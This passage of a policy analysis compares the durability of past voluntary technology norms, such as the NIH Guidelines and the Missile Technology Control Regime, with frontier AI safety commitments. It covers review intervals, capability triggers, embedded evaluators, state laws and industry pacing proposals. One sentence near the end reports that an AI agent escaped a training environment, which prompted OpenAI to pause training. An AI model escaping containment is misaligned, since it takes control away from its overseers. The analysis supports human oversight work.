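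Speed is not always an advantage, however. Anthropic can change its policy without anyone else's consent, and it issued nine versions in under three years, some weaker than the ones before. Whether a rule gets stricter or weaker seems to depend more on whether its writers also have to obey it. Google is the clearest example. It is tightening a deadline that applies mostly to other companies, but it abandoned a pledge that had lost it military contracts. The American agencies that tightened the rules on satellites and synthetic DNA were also writing rules mostly for others.

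DNA manufacturers and the stem cell society are exceptions. The manufacturers have strengthened their own screening protocol, and the society tightened its rules on embryo models in 2025 without waiting for its next full review. Members of both groups had reason to fear that an accident or a scandal would lead to harsher laws. A standing body also needs members who keep participating, and the first consortium of DNA manufacturers became inactive because it relied on volunteers.

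### Cost, rivals and outside pressure

The missile test pledge has no review clause, trigger or committee, but no country is known to have carried out a destructive test since it was adopted. The simplest explanation is that its adherents give up very little by keeping it. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, argues that norms generally affect behaviour more when there is little material incentive to break them. The embryo limit before 2016 and the debris rule both fit this pattern well.

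How much a norm demands only partly explains how long it lasts. In 1974, biologists gave up experiments they could already do, and privately funded American laboratories have apparently stopped growing human embryos at 14 days since 2016, although no federal law requires it. Neither group faced a rival that was about to take a large market. Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause also demanded sacrifices, but both companies faced competition, and both commitments ended. Pressure from rivals also led NIH to relax its rules sooner, and it makes DNA screening harder to sustain.

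Outside pressure, such as a threat of legislation or sanctions, probably helps explain several of the better compliance records, including companies' adherence to the NIH Guidelines and China's early restraint under the cyber accord. It may also explain the AI accord of 2026.

Norms probably also last longer when everyone can see a breach, as with a missile test. But visibility protects a norm only against secret cheating, and it didn't stop Google from withdrawing its weapons pledge in front of its employees and the press.

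Having few actors does less to preserve a norm than one might expect. The US-China accord had only two parties and eroded after about 26 months. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, yet their strictest promises now depend on what their competitors do.

The cases suggest that design features, such as a committee that can change a threshold from 200 letters to 50, mainly keep a norm from becoming outdated. Whether adherents obey the norm depends more on cost, rivals and outside pressure, and a committee cannot by itself make a company turn down a profitable contract.

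Twenty-one norms are too few to prove this. They are also the norms that people remember, because they either lasted or failed conspicuously, so the table would miss a pledge that everybody forgot after a year. The features also tend to occur together. The NIH Guidelines had a yearly review, a standing committee and a link to funding, all while Congress was threatening to legislate, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

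### A check against the Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which was not used to reach these conclusions, offers a partial test of them. The G7 countries announced it in April 1987 as a voluntary agreement to limit exports of missiles and the technology to build them. If the conclusions are right, regular expert meetings should have kept its technical details current, and its consensus rule should have kept its main numerical limits unchanged. Members should also have started to relax it once non-members were winning sales.

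The strictest controls cover any rocket or drone able to carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, and should never export factories for making them. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes an account of how an American working group chose the numbers in 1983. A nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that a new nuclear power's lightest warhead would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group took 300 km as the shortest useful range in Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread.

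The Missile Technology Control Regime had grown from seven countries to 35 by the time SIPRI (2022), a Swedish peace research institute, called for reform. Its members meet several times a year and decide by consensus, but they have no permanent secretariat. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, say three groups of experts continually update the technical list of controlled items. In 2017 the experts added rocket motors that burn gel propellant, according to Murphy (2017). The security non-profit NTI records that the 2024 update changed a single note about iron alloys.

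The 500 kg and 300 km limits still applied in September 2025, more than 38 years after the announcement. By then they covered large, slow surveillance drones that many armed forces wanted for ordinary military use. From 2017 the United States proposed looser treatment for some of these drones, but the members could not agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States decided on its own in July 2020 to apply the weaker controls to certain drones that fly no faster than 800 km per hour, then went further in September 2025 and began to review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft sales.

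Competition was an explicit reason for the reinterpretation. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an American official who wanted the country to be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". No member had to change the text or leave the regime. As with the debris rule, a consensus body kept the old number and a powerful member adopted its own rule, though this time a weaker one.

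The MTCR fits all three expectations, but its design does not explain why it lasted so long. It went 399 months before the American reinterpretation of 2020, and of the 21 norms, only the 14-day limit took longer to weaken. CSIS attributes its early success to the technological lead of the United States and its allies, which left the buyers they refused with few other suppliers. Because this explanation depends on a lack of rivals, it also accounts for the later decline.

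How much the regime achieved is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) reports that the regime has received credit for slowing or stopping several missile programmes, including a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan continued theirs. Mistry, in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that the regime may temporarily weaken a country's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually doing so.

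The 2020 change looks like reasonable maintenance, since it covered only slower drones and left cruise missile controls unchanged. RAND studies had also played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. The 2025 change is harder to defend this way because it no longer depends on a drone's speed. In 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned that an exception for drones could make one for missiles easier to justify. The CSIS brief welcomes the 2025 change but calls it "wholly insufficient", and now argues for supplying missiles to close allies too.

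## What the record implies for frontier AI commitments

An AI company drafting a safety commitment has to choose how often to review it, what triggers its duties, who checks compliance and how the company may back out. The earlier norms offer evidence on each choice, but AI is changing much too fast for the five-year review cycle used for embryo research.

### How far capability moves between reviews

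METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they complete about half the time, based on how long each task would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that this length had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

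Progress may have sped up since then. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, could handle tasks of about 12 hours. Taken literally, the gain over Opus 4.5 means task length doubled every 60 days. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but the figure is useful as a stress test.

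| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long run) | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 135 days (2025) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 60 days (Opus 4.5 to 4.6) | 2.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 68-fold |

The doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% error in the 135-day figure would put annual growth between 5.5-fold and 8-fold.

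A yearly review looks too slow for a frontier AI policy, and six months is probably about the longest sensible interval, even though a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. If a company reviews its policy every six months and then takes three more to agree on changes, its rules can be nine months old before it replaces them. In that time, the length of the tasks models can do grows fourfold. When Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six in October 2024, it raised the expected growth between tests from 1.4-fold to about 2-fold, at that year's pace.

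Forecasts are a poor basis for setting review dates far in advance. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by 5 March she already thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. A company can protect itself by promising a review every six months, or sooner if measured capability doubles or a serious incident occurs.

At this pace, companies have a good argument for rewriting their policies often, because a policy left unchanged for a year dates from a time when agents could manage tasks less than a sixth as long as they can now. Frequent revisions also helped Project Zero correct rules that were not working. But among the norms in the comparison that changed at all, the first revision was usually also the first weakening. Frequent review is therefore easier to defend than frequent revision, because a review can leave a rule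 as it is. NIH's committee did this in 1982, when it refused to make the recombinant DNA rules voluntary.

### What should set off a duty

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training computation to decide which AI models their rules cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, finds that American bills often combine a high computing threshold, inspired by President Biden's 2023 order on AI, with a minimum cost or revenue. The European Union's threshold is lower, and its regulators can also designate a smaller model they consider a systemic risk.

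A threshold on training computation becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a model trained just under a limit of 10^26 operations would match one that needed 8 × 10^26 when the limit was set. The threshold also doesn't account for any ability that developers add by using more computation when the model runs.

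LawAI, a legal research institute, defended compute thresholds in its comments on a draft report about frontier AI for California, calling them useful and necessary even if imperfect, since a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is arbitrary too. The comparison is a fair answer to people who object to any exact number. But driving at 65 is about as dangerous as it was ten years ago, while developers can use 10^26 operations to train a more capable model each year.

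Computation's big advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts. It therefore works better for deciding who has to run tests than for measuring danger, and the EU's power to designate smaller models covers some of those that fall below the threshold.

Tests of ability measure the danger more directly but less precisely. ErnestScribbler found that differences between the people who timed the tasks could shift every model's measured task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 135 days, a duty that begins at a fixed task length could therefore take effect more than five months early or late. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 16 months of progress at that rate.

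General benchmarks can also miss differences that matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the group's benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real work. A trigger tied to the index would not have distinguished them. OpenAI's exercises in which Astra broke into hardened software are a better model for a trigger, because they tested for the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

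When test results are unclear, someone still has to decide which duties apply. OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out the dangerous ability, and Anthropic had adopted its ASL-3 safeguards on similar reasoning. Letting doubt trigger a duty works well as long as the duty is manageable. If doubt alone can force a company to stop training, the company has a strong incentive to conclude that there is no doubt. A drafter could reduce this incentive by having doubt trigger only light duties, such as tighter monitoring and an outside review, and letting the outside reviewer decide whether the more burdensome ones apply.

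### A standards body and evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers.

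The comparison with FINRA leaves out the source of FINRA's power. American law requires firms that sell securities to the public to join it, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. A purely voluntary body would be more like the DNA manufacturers' consortium, which raised standards among its members but could do nothing about firms that stayed out.

If every company in the body had a veto, its standards could stay fixed for years, as the 25-year debris rule did. Majority voting would be faster, but the companies would still be writing their own rules. Giving votes to people outside the companies would reduce that problem. Elon Musk has suggested instead that rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, test each other's models. Rivals would be keen to find faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

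Outside evaluators are already working inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside teams the same access as employees so that they could check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations, including METR, that publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

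This would fill a gap, since several norms in the comparison have no clear date of breach because outsiders could not see what was happening. But evaluators who see a breach may not be able to stop it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed standards of measurement, a duty to fix what the testers find and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a government agency that can order changes.

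OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power evaluators' findings should have over a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators could not block a release under the plan OpenAI published in June. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against overly broad or heavy-handed powers.

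### Before a company weakens its promise

A harsher view is that a promise its author can rewrite is not a commitment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself at all. He observes that new technologies tend to develop where there is money to be made, and that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company was ahead. Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause both fit this view, because each company dropped a rule that limited its business or might soon have done so.

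In this record, how difficult and how public it is to weaken a rule seems to matter more than whether anyone can weaken it. Google can rewrite Project Zero's disclosure deadlines whenever it likes, yet software vendors still take them seriously. Anthropic delayed a large training run after it had removed the clause that might have required a delay. Governments also rewrite binding rules, as a new president did with the rule that made DNA screening a condition of funding.

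AI companies could borrow a procedure from the NIH Guidelines, which after 1978 NIH could change only after 30 days' notice and a public debate. A company could apply stricter rules immediately but give 30 days' notice before weakening any. The delay would matter little, because at the 2025 pace the length of tasks AI can complete grows by only about 17% in 30 days. Anthropic exempted itself from defending against sophisticated insiders eight days before it activated ASL-3. With 30 days' notice, the older, stricter standard would still have applied when ASL-3 took effect.

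The company should also have to explain what it has learned since the last version of its commitments. This requirement would have made it obvious, on the day Google deleted its weapons pledge, that the company was offering no new evidence for doing so.

Embedded evaluators could provide outside review by publishing an opinion before a weaker rule takes effect. This would be especially useful when a company wants to relax its safeguards because it says a rival has none. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to judge that claim better than either company, if confidentiality rules allow. The company could still go against the evaluators' advice, but customers, employees and legislators would know it had done so.

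None of this helps if a company avoids making a promise. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei describes Anthropic's latest steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That is honest, and it also means Anthropic can end the steps without breaking its word.

### What the law now requires

Voluntary frameworks have started to harden into law.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties of a large developer | Outside audit or evaluation |
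|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Optional, on the same terms |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
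| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Keep a safety framework, assess and reduce a wider range of risks, report serious incidents | Expected, with exceptions |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start dates and reporting times for California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date of the Illinois audits. The EU code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show how they meet the binding duties in the AI Act.

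A company can still weaken the framework it has to publish. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and review it every year, but the developer can change the text if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after it applies. The New York and Illinois laws have a similar structure, so the same is probably true there. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

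The European rules go somewhat further. A signatory can rewrite its framework if it records what it changed and why, but the AI Act separately requires it to reduce systemic risks. A signatory that weakened its framework too far could break the law even if it followed the new version exactly.

CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed and that laws passed when they mirrored what companies already did. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and none of the newer state bills includes its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Legislators in California and New York also removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them. So if companies relax a promise before legislators turn industry practice into law, the law will probably copy the weaker version.

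### Would law solve the problem of rivals, or freeze the rules?

Competition is the best argument for law. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary but could not solve the problem alone, according to the summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

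The satellite rules support this argument. When the FCC cut the time limit for disposing of satellites to five years, every company that wanted an American licence faced the same requirement, and none could gain by keeping the old limit. Current AI laws do much less to equalise costs because they mostly hold each company to commitments it wrote itself, so a careful company takes on stricter obligations than a careless rival.

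Competitors have shown restraint without being legally required to. American laboratories have apparently kept to the 14-day limit on embryo research, for example, but they were not competing for a huge market. The commercial stakes in frontier AI are enormous, so law looks necessary for any costly promise. It would not be enough, because American law cannot bind a Chinese developer that does no business in the United States.

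The opposite worry is that a statute would lock in today's ideas. An article in Lawfare argues that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static technology, and that their definitions may not fit future models. The British embryo limit shows how hard it is to change a number once it is in an Act of Parliament. But voluntary rules, such as the DNA screening guidance and the 25-year debris rule, have been just as slow to change.

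How quickly a rule can be changed seems to depend more on how many parties must agree than on whether the rule is law, so a legislature can put the duty in the statute and let an agency set the numbers. California's SB 53 does part of this by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, but legislators still have to adopt them.

Congress can also move faster than its reputation suggests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing frontier developers, went from discussion draft to introduction on 23 July 2026 in seven weeks. OpenAI backs the bill's requirement for outside evaluators inside the companies. But Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill was still not law by 4 December, 134 days after its introduction. At the 2025 pace, the length of tasks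 AI can complete doubles in that time. Most measures in another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start, and task length would grow about 17-fold over that period at the same pace.

OpenAI's *AI policy window* warns that there is limited time to set up lasting safeguards before capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. The arithmetic supports that warning and is also a reason to write laws that an agency can update.

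### Two proposals to slow down together

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for limits that would apply to all frontier developers.

| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Using a new model to improve later ones; training or deploying models past certain thresholds | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| Condition for continuing | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first; matching gains in safety and security at each threshold | Proof of enough safeguards at each threshold |
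| Who enforces it | The government | Not specified |
| What remains open | Where the thresholds lie | The first limit, the checker and the penalty |

Amodei wants both limits in law, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The waiting period is meant to keep AI models from building their successors faster than people can follow. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set a floor, letting states go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points but is less impressed by Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top" on safety, because a company that leads by example also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI sooner.

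Anthropic has started with a wait of 14 days, during which it will use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of competitive pressure. The gap is also roughly what one would expect from the record. A company acting alone accepts much weaker limits than it would like everyone to accept, though Amodei says the wait may get longer.

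Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effects of these steps. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic maintained it throughout. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's text covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to qualify.

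Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would rather limit the computation that companies use for AI research. It thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is long enough for a 90-day wait but not for a delay of several years. The US-China cyber accord shows that the two governments can agree on a narrow promise, but that such a promise may not outlast a change in relations. An AI agreement would be harder to check than a ban on missile tests, because a training run leaves no debris for other countries to track.

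OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition has real benefits but that people must keep control over their own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits OpenAI wants would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. It wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind.

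OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. A single number that every company can calculate would be harder to reinterpret than a private judgment about research speed. But scores have fallen by only about 0.2 points since GPT-3.5, so a limit would have to be very precise. The published scores also describe pretraining, and a company can make a model more capable afterwards. Pachocki partly accepts this objection, since he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He also wants companies to check each other's safety claims.

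The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* warns that OpenAI will find it hard to get every developer to agree. Stanciuc recalls Altman saying that no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do, but the escape clause in OpenAI's own framework depends on rivals' actions, which complicates the request. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

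A first limit also has to be high enough that models don't pass it before the companies agree on it. If agreement took a year and task length kept growing at its 2025 pace, models would by then have passed any limit below 6.5 times the present level. The companies could avoid this by adopting a temporary limit immediately and negotiating the permanent one while it applied, much as biologists in 1974 paused their experiments before they met at Asilomar.
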